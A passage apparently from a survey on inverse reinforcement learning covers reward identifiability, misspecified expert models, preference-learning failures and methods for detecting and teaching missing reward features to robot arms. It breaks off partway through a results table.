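Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen after any change in the dynamics, even in a single state, and after any change in the discount factor if actions affect what happens next. For any expert policy, some rewards that explain it come arbitrarily close to ranking policies in opposite orders in the new setting. This is a worst case, and a learner that penalises large rewards would be unlikely to return values of ±1,000. Making the reward depend only on the current state rules out redistribution. Without some such restriction, transfer is not guaranteed.

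### Additional environments and fewer features

A second expert in a different environment can remove most of the ambiguity. Consider two maximum entropy experts with the same reward r(s, a). By the softened planning equations, expert i's policy satisfies

r(s, a) = log πᵢ(a | s) + Vᵢ(s) − γᵢEᵢ[Vᵢ(s′)]

The learner knows the policies but not the value functions V₁ and V₂. Since the left side is the same for both experts, the learner can set the two right sides equal. With n states and m actions, this gives nm linear equations in 2n unknowns, or 5,120 equations in 2,048 unknowns for a 32 by 32 grid with five actions. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to the reward changes neither policy. If the equations have rank 2n − 1, they determine the reward up to that constant.

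*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that such a rank condition is necessary and sufficient. The condition depends on the transition probabilities and discount factors, so a designer can check it before collecting demonstrations. Two identical environments fail it because their equations imply only that V₁ = V₂.

The result assumes that both environments have the same states. A second office where the carpeted corridors are also the quiet ones would not help the robot choose between its two features, because neither office has a corridor with only one of these properties.

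Removing features also reduces the ambiguity. If the robot's designer supplies only the carpet feature, the demonstrations completely determine its weight. The learned reward is then correct if the person likes carpet and wrong if they like quiet. It fits the training data equally well either way, so the designer cannot detect the mistake from the fit.

### A wrong model of the expert

So far, we have assumed the learner knows how the expert turns rewards into actions. If the learner is wrong about this, it can infer the wrong reward even with unlimited data and correct features.

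Even the two standard noise models can imply contradictory rewards for the same behavior. Suppose action a leads to a single outcome worth 1, while action b leads to a choice of ten outcomes worth 0.9 each. With no discounting, a maximum entropy expert values b at 0.9 + log 10, or about 3.2, because it counts the variety of options as a benefit, so it chooses b 90% of the time. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert would conclude that the best outcome after b is worth 2.2 more than the outcome of a, when it is worth 0.1 less.

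Skalse and Abate worked out which errors of this kind are harmless. If the learner needs the correct ranking of policies, the only harmless error under either noise model is a wrong temperature (how noisy the expert is). No error is harmless under the optimality model. If the learner needs only the optimal policies, the Boltzmann model works for any expert that tries every action but chooses the optimal ones most often.

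In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured how large the resulting errors can be. They use a distance between rewards that is 0 when the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. This distance can be at least 0.5, or arbitrarily close to it, however small the error in the learner's discount factor or transition probabilities.

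An example with a larger error shows how a wrong discount factor distorts the learned reward. A person with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses between a prize worth 1 now and a prize worth 1.5 in five steps. The later prize has a present value of 1.5 × 0.9⁵ = 0.89, so the person usually takes the first. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 would explain the same choices by valuing the later prize at 0.89/0.99⁵ = 0.93. If both prizes were available immediately, the learner would choose the one worth 1 to the person over the one worth 1.5.

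Small errors in the observed policy can matter too. A Boltzmann-rational person who prefers one option by 0.01 chooses it 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers the alternative by 0.01 chooses it 49.75% of the time. After 40,000 choices, the standard error is still half the gap between these two rates. Mistaking one preference for the other matters little if the person is nearly indifferent, but someone with strong preferences and very noisy behaviour would produce the same data. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous model of behaviour has pairs of nearly opposite rewards with almost identical policies.

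These are also worst cases, and better models of people seem to help. Skalse and Abate mention an empirical study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced those errors.

A flexible reward makes a wrong behavioural model harder to notice. As with AIRL's f, a reward equal to log π(a | s) makes the maximum entropy model reproduce any policy that gives every action some probability. Suppose somebody walking to a library misremembers the map and takes the wrong turning 80% of the time. This reward is −0.22 for the wrong turning and −1.61 for the right one, so a robot that maximised it would always go the wrong way. A reward that depended only on reaching the library could not favour the wrong turning. It would fit the data badly, which would suggest that something was wrong with the model.

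### Preferences, planning and simplicity

If no fixed model of human behaviour is right, the learner could try to infer the model along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour cannot determine both, even for a learner that prefers simple explanations.

A planner here is any function that turns a reward into a policy. A person's planner includes all of their biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward together explain a person if the planner, given that reward, produces the person's policy. Any reward can therefore explain the person when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy. Observing the person in more environments does not necessarily help, since a planner can be irrational in all of them.

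The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and they give three pairs that are simple but useless:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| always follows the observed policy | zero everywhere |
| maximises immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise |
| minimises immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise |

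They argue that in any pair that explains the person, applying the planner to the reward gives the person's policy. A few more lines of code turn that policy into any of the three pairs above. So each of these three is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that explains the person.

The same method produces an explanation in which the person has the opposite preferences. Someone who likes chocolate and plans sensibly would behave identically to someone who hates chocolate and plans to get the worst possible outcome. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes very little code.

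This shows that bad explanations are nearly as simple as the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the bad ones. In support, they argue that a true account of human biases must be very detailed, that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and that nobody has yet found a simple way to separate preferences from mistakes.

The true pair could still be the shortest way to generate the policy. Human behaviour is complicated, and its shortest description might well be in terms of what people want and how they plan. The useless pairs would then be a little longer. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, just ten extra bits make a pair about 1,000 times less likely. But a ten-bit difference in length can reverse in another programming language.

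The argument may also prove too much. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and simplicity seems to be a good guide for them even though one could construct useless divisions, such as a "law" that lists every event. One response is that physicists can test their theories by prediction, whereas all the pairs in this problem predict the same behaviour and differ in which parts of it a helpful machine should support and which it should correct.

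The reversed pair is the hardest to rule out by simplicity alone. Assuming that people usually do better than chance by their own standards would exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone cannot justify them, and they think a few might be enough. Every method in the earlier sections makes one by assuming that the expert is optimal or noisily optimal. Good features cannot replace these assumptions, because the planner that ignores its reward is compatible with every reward those features can express.

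### Rewards that depend on the wrong features

Experiments show that learned rewards do pick up irrelevant features, even with plenty of data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward networks on comparisons between pairs of paths instead of demonstrations. The model of the person is the maximum entropy formula with only two paths to choose from:

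P(B preferred to A) = exp r(B) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

Tien and colleagues generated the preferences from a known reward, so they could check the learned rewards against it. In three simulated tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon or scratch an itch. The networks learned from 52,326 comparisons, and their inputs contained all the information needed to compute the true reward. The researchers then trained one policy on each learned reward and another on the true reward, with three random seeds for each.

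| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward was at fault, not policy training, because it scored the bad policy higher than the good one in all three tasks. In the reaching task, the bad policy scored 45.0 and the good one 3.4. The bad policy made the arm fold up and spin. Fast joints had been slightly more common in high-reward states, so the network learned a small positive reward for speed, and the policy exploited this by moving the arm far faster than any arm in the training data.

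Joint speed was a distractor feature, and performance on the reaching task improved almost linearly as the researchers removed distractors. Removing them did not help on the feeding task, where the network had misused a relevant feature. Most training paths approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the network learned to reduce the signed distance to the mouth rather than its absolute value. The robot then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

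The scratching task directly tests whether a network builds the composite features it needs. A successful scratch depends on contact, movement since the last contact and limited force, all of which the network could compute from its inputs. The learned policy failed to scratch the itch even when the researchers added more data, used a larger network or removed distractors. Performance rose sharply when they added a hand-designed feature that indicated whether a scratch had occurred.

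Missing information caused a different kind of failure in a separate feeding test, where success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when the reward network could not observe the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward network needed that information.

Demonstrations might avoid some of these failures. If a maximum entropy model started to expect a spinning arm, the gradient would lower the reward for spinning. Tien and colleagues' reward got no such correction because they fixed it before training the policy. But the correction works only in the training environment. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent can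 confuse getting the coin with running to the right, and practicing on such levels would never reveal the difference.

### Returning a set of rewards

Some recent methods leave the ambiguity unresolved and work with the feasible set, which contains every reward consistent with the data. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) treat each piece of evidence as a constraint on the reward. A demonstration might imply that the expert's policy is optimal, and a comparison might imply that one path is worth at least as much as another. The learner then chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over the rewards that satisfy every constraint.

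In the office example, suppose the learner knows that neither weight is negative. The demonstrations fix their sum at 1, so the feasible set is the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). In the new building, three ways of choosing a route give different results:

| Rule | Route | Loss if only carpet matters | Loss if only quiet matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick any feasible reward, such as (0, 1) | B | 3 | 0 |
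| Minimise the largest possible loss | A with probability 0.6, otherwise B | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Minimise the average loss | A | 0 | 2 |

Most existing algorithms follow the first rule, because they return whichever feasible reward the optimiser happens to reach. The second rule has the best guarantee, but it can be too cautious and is often hard to compute.

The third rule is easier to apply because returns are linear in the reward. The policy with the lowest average loss is therefore the optimal policy for the average reward, which is (0.5, 0.5) here. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) derive a formula for this average, or centroid, over a bounded part of the feasible set and give an algorithm that estimates it from demonstrations.

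The average depends on how the learner weights the rewards, and Lazzati and Metelli show that even a uniform prior is biased. For example, suppose one action leads to outcome x and another leads to a choice between y and z. If the three rewards are independent and uniform, x is the best outcome only a third of the time. So before the learner has seen any behaviour, the optimal policy is twice as likely to start with the second action as with the first. Lazzati and Metelli propose priors that make all policies equally likely.

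The middle of a feasible set may not be a feasible reward. If the robot knew that exactly one of its two features mattered, only (1, 0) and (0, 1) would be possible, and their midpoint would be wrong. Lazzati and Metelli show that the reward with the smallest worst-case error can lie outside the feasible set in this way. That reward can still be a sensible choice when the learner must return a single reward.

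Feasible sets can also be built from a bound on the size of human error, without a detailed model of it. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that each of several demonstrators loses at most a stated amount of reward compared with the optimal policy. Each demonstrator's behavior rules out the rewards under which the loss would exceed that amount. Adding demonstrators can only shrink the set, and together they can identify suitable rewards even if none of them is close to optimal. The paper gives examples where maximum entropy and ranking methods keep a constant error while the feasible set shrinks to the right rewards.

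The bounds now determine which rewards are excluded, as the noise model did before. A stated bound that is too small can exclude the true reward, while one that is too large excludes very few rewards. A constant reward satisfies every bound because it makes all policies equally good, so Kim and colleagues still need another rule to choose among the remaining rewards.

A feasible set does let the learner calculate how much it could lose by not knowing the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for a given use. For the office robot, it is 0 in the training building and 1.2 in the new one. If 1.2 is too high, the robot needs more evidence, and the most useful evidence would come from a corridor that is carpeted or quiet but not both. However, the calculation covers only rewards in the hypothesis space, so it would not reveal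 a problem if the person actually cared about avoiding stairs.

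## Detecting a missing feature and asking a person to teach it

If the person cares about something outside the robot's hypothesis space, the robot first has to detect this. Bobu and colleagues built a detector for it in 2020. A year later, they had the robot ask the person to teach it a new feature when it detected that one was missing.

### Confidence in the available features

The detector uses the inverse temperature β, which describes how closely the person's behaviour follows a given reward. Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues treat it as a second unknown and update a joint belief b(w, β) after each demonstration ζ:

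b′(w, β) = P(ζ | w, β) b(w, β) / Σ_v,κ P(ζ | v, κ) b(v, κ)

Here P(ζ | w, β) is the maximum entropy model with β in the exponent, and the sum runs over every available weight vector v and inverse temperature κ. At β = 0 all paths are equally likely, whatever the weights. A high β for some w means this reward predicts the person's behaviour well, while a low β under every w means no available reward predicts it much better than chance. For this to work, the weight vectors must all have the same norm, because doubling w and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged.

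The joint belief keeps the evidence that the cup-carrying robot discarded in the earlier example, where two false hypotheses gave each downward push probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001. If the robot also considers β = 0 and there are 100 possible pushes, β = 0 gives each push a probability of 0.01. When all four combinations start out equally likely, a single push raises the probability of β = 0 from 50% to 87%. After ten pushes, β = 0 is almost certain and the two hypotheses are equally likely again.

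Depending on the setting, the robot should then stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input and carry on with its task.

Bobu and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot arm that moves a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot has three features: speed of movement, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop. To keep the computation manageable, it considers 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and it samples 1,500 paths instead of using all possible ones. After a perfect, computer-generated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, most of the robot's belief was on the correct weights and the highest β. A person's shakier demonstration of the same preference led to the same weights with a lower β. The third demonstration, also perfect, kept the cup away from the person's body, for which the robot had no feature. After this demonstration, the belief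 was spread almost evenly over the weights, at the lowest values of β.

### Physical corrections

When somebody pushes the arm in the middle of a task, the robot has to respond at once, and the full belief update is too slow. Bobu and colleagues replace it with a test of how efficient the push was. The robot works out how the push u would bend its planned path and how the bent path would change its features. Then it computes u*, the smallest push that would have changed the features by the same amount. If people avoid wasted effort, the probability of u is approximately proportional to

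β^(k/2) exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is how much the person minds effort. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives the most likely β:

k/(2β) − λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) = 0

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Suppose the robot's only feature is the cup's distance from the table, pushes have two dimensions, and λ is 1. A person who wants the cup lower pushes down with strength 3 and accidentally sideways with strength 0.5. The smallest push with the same effect on the feature is 3 straight down, so β̂ = 2/(2(9.25 − 9)) = 4. Another person wants the cup further from the edge of the table and pushes sideways with strength 3 and down with strength 0.5. A downward push of 0.5 alone would have changed the feature by the same amount, so β̂ = 2/(2(9.25 − 0.25)), or about 0.11. The robot can conclude that the second person probably wanted something other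 than a change in the cup's distance from the table.

From β̂ and the size of the feature change, the robot estimates the probability p that its features explain the push. This requires calibration on earlier pushes for which the researchers knew the answer. The weights then change by

w′ = w + αp(f(ζ_D) − f(ζ_R))

where ζ_R is the planned path, ζ_D is the path after the push, and α is a step size. Earlier methods in effect set p to 1 every time. With p near 0, the robot leaves its weights almost unchanged.

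### Tests of the detector

Twelve people guided a real seven-joint arm through the cup task while trying to respect one preference at a time. When the preference was to avoid the laptop, the robot assigned a high β to the correct weights for ten of the twelve demonstrations. When the preference was to keep the cup away from the person's body, the robot correctly had low confidence in every reward.

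Two other cases went less well. In one, people again protected their own bodies but started from a different position, and some of their paths happened to avoid the laptop too. The robot explained these paths with its laptop feature and assigned high confidence to that explanation. This is the same ambiguity as between carpet and quiet in the office, and the detector cannot catch it because it does not flag a wrong reward that fits the data well.

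The other case produced low confidence even though the robot had the right feature. The researchers had defined closeness to the table as a sum over the whole path, so the ideal movement was to drop the cup to table height immediately and then slide it along, but people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy and did not determine the weights, although all twelve together did. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

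For corrections, another 12 people each pushed the arm to change a particular feature. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot's feature set included that feature than when it did not (p = 0.0017). Pushes about a missing feature still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learns from every push would adjust weights the person did not mean to change.

A final study with 12 participants tested whether the detector improves learning. The robot carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two, and in one task of each pair it lacked the relevant feature. When the feature was missing, the robot with the detector ended up with features significantly closer to the desired ones than a robot with a fixed β did (p = 0.001), and its weights moved less during learning (p = 0.0025). Participants also reported less unintended learning (p = 0.0046). When the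 feature was present, the two methods did not differ significantly on either measure. This is consistent with the detector doing no harm when it isn't needed, although a study of 12 people could easily miss a small harm.

These robots all had only a few features. In a richer hypothesis space, β may stay high because a missing feature can be mistaken for noise. Bobu and colleagues consider this the most important limitation and expect that only a large and varied set of inputs would reveal the problem. If the reward is a network that can output log π(a | s), β might never fall. The detector is therefore most useful for small sets of named features.

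### Feature traces

The robot can infer from a low β that a feature is missing, but not which one. It could ask for full demonstrations and train a neural network on the raw state. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) instead have it ask only about the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues extended this method, known as FERL, in 2022.

The person teaches the feature with feature traces. In each trace, they move the arm so that the feature's value falls from high to low along the way. To teach closeness to the laptop, for example, they start with the gripper directly above the laptop and move it outwards until the distance feels comfortable. They then repeat this from other heights and in other directions. They never have to give the feature a number, which people do unreliably.

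A neural network φ learns the feature from the order of the states. The probability it assigns to state s having a higher value than state s′ is

P(s ≻ s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′))

The first part of the training loss penalises the network for putting states in the wrong order. It runs over all pairs in which s comes before s′ in the same trace:

L_ord = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′)

The pair adds 0.31 to the loss if φ is 1 at the earlier state and 0 at the later one, and 1.31 if the values are reversed.

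Order within each trace is not enough. One trace could run from 1 down to 0.5 and another from 0.5 down to 0, and the network would then give the safe end of the first the same value as the spot above the laptop where the second began. The second part of the loss therefore pairs the starting states of different traces with each other, and likewise their final states, and pushes each pair towards equal values:

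L_equiv = −Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)]

Each term has its minimum, 1.39, when the two values are equal, and rises to 1.63 when they differ by 1. The total loss is L_ord + λL_equiv, where λ is now the weight on L_equiv.

Ten traces of 31 states contain 4,650 ordered pairs but only 90 pairs of endpoints, so Bobu and colleagues set λ to 10 and repeat the endpoint pairs in the training data. The traces contain somewhat less information than the number of ordered pairs suggests, because the 30 comparisons between neighbouring states in each trace imply all the others.

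Some features have no simple path from their highest value to their lowest. For these, the person can say that a trace starts or ends partway, for instance at 30% of the feature's range.

### From a correction to a new feature

In the online version, the robot is already at work with a few features when the person pushes it:

1. The robot estimates β̂ from the push.
2. If β̂ is above a threshold, it updates its weights as usual.
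3. If not, it pauses and asks for feature traces.
4. It trains a network on the traces and adds the result to its features with a weight of zero.
5. It returns to the original push, uses it to set the weight of the new feature, and plans a new path.

The push that revealed the missing feature also shows whether to raise or lower the new feature's weight. The robot decides when it needs a feature, and the person only has to know what they were trying to correct, whereas in Haug and colleagues' work on teaching risk the person has to know the whole reward.

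The offline version starts with no features. The person teaches each feature with its own traces and then gives a few demonstrations. The robot learns the feature weights from these demonstrations by the maximum entropy method. It estimates the sum over paths from samples that are good under the current reward, as guided cost learning does.

### Tests on a robot arm

The researchers first checked whether traces can teach a feature accurately. The network's input was a raw state of 27 numbers, the coordinates of the arm's seven joints and two objects. For features that concern the gripper's orientation, it received the gripper's rotation instead. They taught six features:

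- height above the table
- whether the cup is upright
- horizontal closeness to a laptop
- the same closeness with the laptop in positions not used for training
- closeness to a person, which counts more in front of them than beside them
- being above or between two objects

The researchers recorded 20 traces per feature, or 40 for the moved laptop and the pair of objects, and trained networks on subsets of these. On 10,000 random arm positions, many far from any trace, the learned features were much closer to the true ones than an untrained network was. Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. With ten traces, the network learned only the general shape of the two-object feature. It learned the finer structure when they cut the input to the nine relevant coordinates, so the irrelevant ones were part of the problem.

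The researchers then compared FERL with deep maximum entropy learning in three tasks. The robot already had two features, and the true reward gave equal weight to one of these and one it lacked. The other known feature, the cup's angle, was a distractor. The comparison method trained a network on the 27 raw numbers and also received the two known features. Each method had up to ten examples. The researchers chose informative demonstrations for the comparison method, and these were about twice as long as FERL's traces.

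FERL outperformed the comparison method on every measure. After the researchers rescaled both rewards to run from 0 to 1, FERL's reward was closer to the true one in all three tasks and with any number of examples. Its planned paths earned more true reward over 100 pairs of start and goal positions, and it assigned higher probability to paths that were optimal under the true reward. FERL's error also fell as it received more traces, while the comparison method's error showed no such trend with more demonstrations.

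The comparison network had roughly 20,000 parameters and was trained on at most ten demonstrations, so its poor result is not surprising. Bobu and colleagues accept that much more data might close the gap. The true reward was also an exact weighted sum of features that the teacher knew and could demonstrate, and all the traces came from experts who understood the algorithm. The repeated runs drew on the same small collection of traces, so the very small p-values provide little evidence of how the result would vary between teachers.

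In the offline tests, the true reward depended on one, two or three features. FERL received one demonstration and up to ten traces per feature, while the other method received 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. Both methods planned equally good paths when the reward depended only on the table feature, but FERL planned better ones with two and three features.

### Features taught by novices

Twelve people who had not used FERL before taught the table, laptop and person features with ten traces each. Because of the pandemic, they did this in a simulator, dragging the arm with a mouse. One commented, "With manual control of the arm it would have been a lot easier." Their features were far better than those of an untrained network and not significantly worse than features taught by experts in the same simulator (p = 0.096).

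The researchers then built rewards from the novices' features. When the robot lacked just one feature, FERL still beat deep maximum entropy learning, even though the other method learned from experts' demonstrations on the real arm. But when the robot built its whole reward from the novices' features, the two methods did not differ significantly.

Bobu and colleagues reasonably suggest that the simulator made the traces noisy and note that the comparison favoured the other method. The contrast between the two results also suggests that the online version succeeded partly because of its hand-designed features. Half of the true reward in that version came from a feature that was exactly right, whereas every feature in the offline version was an approximation. The robot had no way to reject a poor feature, although the researchers propose that it could check whether β rises after it adds the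 feature, or show the person what it has learned.

### Why traces might work better than demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues attribute FERL's advantage mainly to learning features and weights separately. A demonstration combines information about what matters to the person and how much each thing matters compared with the others. A trace concerns one feature at a time, so demonstrations or corrections are then used only to learn the weights, which takes little data because there are few of them.

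They mention two other differences. Traces pass through bad states that good demonstrations avoid, such as the space right above the laptop. A trace also orders individual states, while a demonstration is evidence only about the total reward of a path.

The experiments don't show which of these explanations is right, because FERL differs from the comparison method in all three ways at once. The coverage of bad states could account for much of the gap. Wulfmeier and colleagues' networks had the same weakness with stairs, and a designed cost map helped without anyone teaching features separately. A fairer test would give the comparison network some states from the same regions, ranked by total reward instead of by a single feature.

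The teacher also supplies information that is not part of the data budget. A person who teaches three features tells the robot how many features there are, what each one depends on, and where each reaches its highest and lowest values. The comparison method has to learn all of this from behaviour.

### What the person has to know and show

FERL requires a person who can identify the missing feature and demonstrate it. The study's participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach and showed them pictures of the practice feature in advance. Nobody has tested whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly, as they would if they had just pushed the robot in irritation. Some preferences may be too abstract to demonstrate, and Bobu and colleagues give comfort as an example. They also expect hard constraints, where the value jumps instead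 of falling gradually, to be tedious to teach.

The features also depend only on the state. With the inputs used here, a person could not teach the arm to slow down near people, because joint positions at a single moment do not determine speed.

### Correlated inputs

Bobu and colleagues found that the raw state needed a lot of preparation. A complete description of the arm and the objects takes 97 numbers, including all the joint angles and rotations. These are highly redundant, since the angles determine the rest of the arm's position. When the gripper moves away from the laptop, the wrist and elbow usually move too, so a network trained on so few traces often fit them using the wrong joint.

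The researchers first cut the input to 36 numbers: the 27 coordinates and the nine entries of the gripper's rotation matrix. Networks trained on all 36 still learned poor versions of two features, closeness to a person and closeness to a moved laptop, so in the main experiments they gave each network only the coordinates or only the rotation matrix, whichever the feature required. A person therefore still selected the inputs for each feature, though at a coarser level than before.

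They also tried to automate this choice. The robot trained one network on each group of inputs with half of the traces, tested both on the other half and kept the group whose network predicted the order better. It chose correctly in about 85% of experiments. When it chose wrongly, the learned feature was worse than if it had used all the inputs. The robot could instead ask the person whether the feature concerns position or orientation.

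### Asking which movements are similar

People may not be able to break their preferences down into features. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore shows them three robot movements and asks which two are most similar. This assumes that two movements seem similar to a person if they agree on everything the person cares about, even if the arm's positions differ a lot.

A network φ turns each movement into a short list of numbers, and d is the squared distance between two such lists. If a person picks A and B as the similar pair and leaves out C, the loss is

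max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0) + max(d(A, B) − d(B, C) + α, 0)

The loss is zero once C is further from both A and B than A is from B, by at least the margin α. The robot then keeps φ fixed and learns a reward on top of it from comparisons between pairs of movements. Since the similarity questions are not about any particular task, one representation can serve many people with different preferences.

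In simulation, the method had to recover four features of an arm's movement from 2,037 raw numbers. With 100 similarity questions, its rewards were no better than those built on a random network. With 1,000 questions, its rewards predicted simulated preferences better than rewards built on any alternative, including networks trained to compress the movements and networks trained on the preferences of 10 or 50 simulated people. A random network often did better than the networks trained on preferences. Bobu and colleagues suspect that the preference-trained networks had learned features that only happened to correlate with the training rewards.

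Ten people then each answered 100 similarity questions about movements that varied in height above the table and distance from a laptop. The representation learned from their answers predicted these two features with about half the error of a random network. It also improved predictions of each person's preferences (p = 0.025), even when that person had contributed no similarity answers (p = 0.043). The improvement was much smaller than in simulation.

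Similarity questions don't fully separate features from weights either. Suppose movement A is low and near the laptop, B is low and far from it, and C is high and near it. A matches B in height and C in distance from the laptop, so the answer depends on which difference matters more to the person, a difficulty some participants reported. The researchers had also told participants about the two features beforehand, so the study does not show that the method can uncover features nobody has named. The method's output is also harder to check than a feature taught with traces, because no person assigned a meaning to any of the numbers in the learned list.

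### Features whose importance depends on context

A robot with the right features can still go wrong if their importance changes. For example, the distance from a stove matters only when the stove is hot. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) handles this with calibrated features. A calibrated feature φᵢ′(s) adjusts the value of an ordinary feature φᵢ(s) based on the full state s. The reward is a weighted sum of these adjusted values.

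In the simplest case, let c be 1 if the arm is close to the stove and h be 1 if the stove is hot. The person wants a penalty only when both are 1, so the calibrated feature is the conjunction ch. No weighted sum of c and h can express this, for the same reason that a linear learner failed in Objectworld. For each feature separately, the robot must find which of its many state variables corresponds to h.

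The method learns the adjustment from questions that isolate one feature, such as distance from the stove. A person sees two states and says in which one the robot respects that feature better, or that there is no difference. If the stove is cold in both states, the answer should be "no difference" wherever the arm is. The network is trained on these answers with much the same losses as in FERL.

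Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, in which an arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil. The state consisted of 23 numbers, two of which described the context, such as the heat of the stove and the sharpness of the utensil. To reach the same accuracy, the method needed a tenth as many preference questions as networks trained on several tasks at once. With 5 to 10 of these questions, it was up to 15% more accurate than those networks. Its advantage was smaller when the context affected all three features instead of one. In the one-feature tests, the researchers assumed that people could say which feature the context affected, so the method could use all 100 of its preliminary questions on that feature.

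Twelve people then taught their own preferences in person. They rated the calibrated features as significantly closer to what they wanted than the ordinary ones, even after only 25 questions, and the ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 questions. Their preferences varied a good deal. For the distance between a utensil and a person, six broadly agreed and the other six had five variations, so a single designed feature would have suited only half of them.

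The learned adjustments were less reliable in the simulated tasks, where heat and fullness varied continuously. The network sometimes failed to learn that a feature stops mattering, for example when the stove is off or the cup is empty. The method also cannot add a feature that the robot lacks, because it builds each calibrated feature from an existing one that a person can understand and ask about. Feature traces could supply the missing features, and Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest that language models could write them as code.

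## Features selected from polynomial candidates or proposed by language models

FERL needs a teacher who knows which feature the robot lacks and can demonstrate it. Two newer approaches don't need such a teacher. The first generates candidate features with a formula and keeps those that help explain the demonstrations. The second has a language model propose features, using what it has learned from text about the things people tend to care about.

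In some recent work, a person still chooses the features. For example, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) learns a reward for a language model's responses from a fixed set of features that a practitioner picks.

### Polynomial candidates

Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build candidate features from the numbers that describe the state, such as the position and speed of a cart. The candidates are these numbers, their squares, and the products of each pair. A state of d numbers gives d + d(d + 1)/2 candidates, or 14 when d = 4.

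With a linear reward, a maximum entropy learner matches the expert's average value of every feature. If it matches the averages of x and x², it also matches the variance of x, which is E[x²] − E[x]². If it matches the averages of y and xy too, it also matches the covariance between x and y. A learner with all the polynomial candidates up to degree two therefore reproduces the mean and covariance of the states in the demonstrations.

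Suppose x is the angle of a pole and the expert keeps it at 0. A policy that alternates between angles of −1 and 1 also has an average angle of 0, so distinguishing it from the expert requires another feature, such as x², whose average is 0 for the expert and 1 for the alternating policy.

Quadratic features can also fail to distinguish policies that the true reward separates. Suppose policy A spends half its time at −1 and half at 1, while policy B spends three quarters of its time at 0 and an eighth each at −2 and 2. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so every reward that is linear in x and x² has the same average under both. If the true reward penalises only angles beyond 1.5 in either direction, B is penalised a quarter of the time and A never is. Adding x⁴ as a feature would distinguish the two policies, since its average is 1 for A and 4 for B, but adding x³ would not, since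 its average is 0 for both.

### The selection rule

The maximum entropy model makes a path's log-probability linear in its features, so a feature that matters should help predict how probable each path is. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki estimate these probabilities from the demonstrations. They place a small bell curve on every state the expert visited and add up the curves to get a density. They then multiply the densities along a path to estimate its probability.

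They then score each candidate with an F-statistic, which measures how well a straight line through the candidate's values predicts the log-probabilities. If ρ is the correlation between the two and N is the number of demonstrations,

F = ρ²(N − 2)/(1 − ρ²)

The learner keeps the candidates with the highest scores and fits their weights by the usual maximum entropy method.

For example, suppose each of four demonstrations holds the pole near one angle:

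| Angle x | x² | Estimated log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | −2.1 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 4 | −1.9 |

The F-statistic is about 0.03 for x and 112 for x². The learner keeps x², and the fit should then give it a negative weight.

The rule is fast because it does not solve the decision process, but it can miss important features. If the expert holds a cup perfectly upright in every demonstration, the tilt does not vary, so it cannot correlate with anything. The density is also high wherever the expert spends a lot of time, even if only because every path starts there. And since the rule scores each candidate separately, it cannot distinguish features that always have the same value, like carpet and quiet in the office example.

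### Results on three control tasks

Baimukashev and colleagues tested the method on three standard simulations: swinging a pendulum upright, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging a two-part arm above a certain height (Acrobot). The table gives the average true reward over 10 test runs, and higher is better.

| Reward features | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −467.78 | 8.40 | −500.00 |
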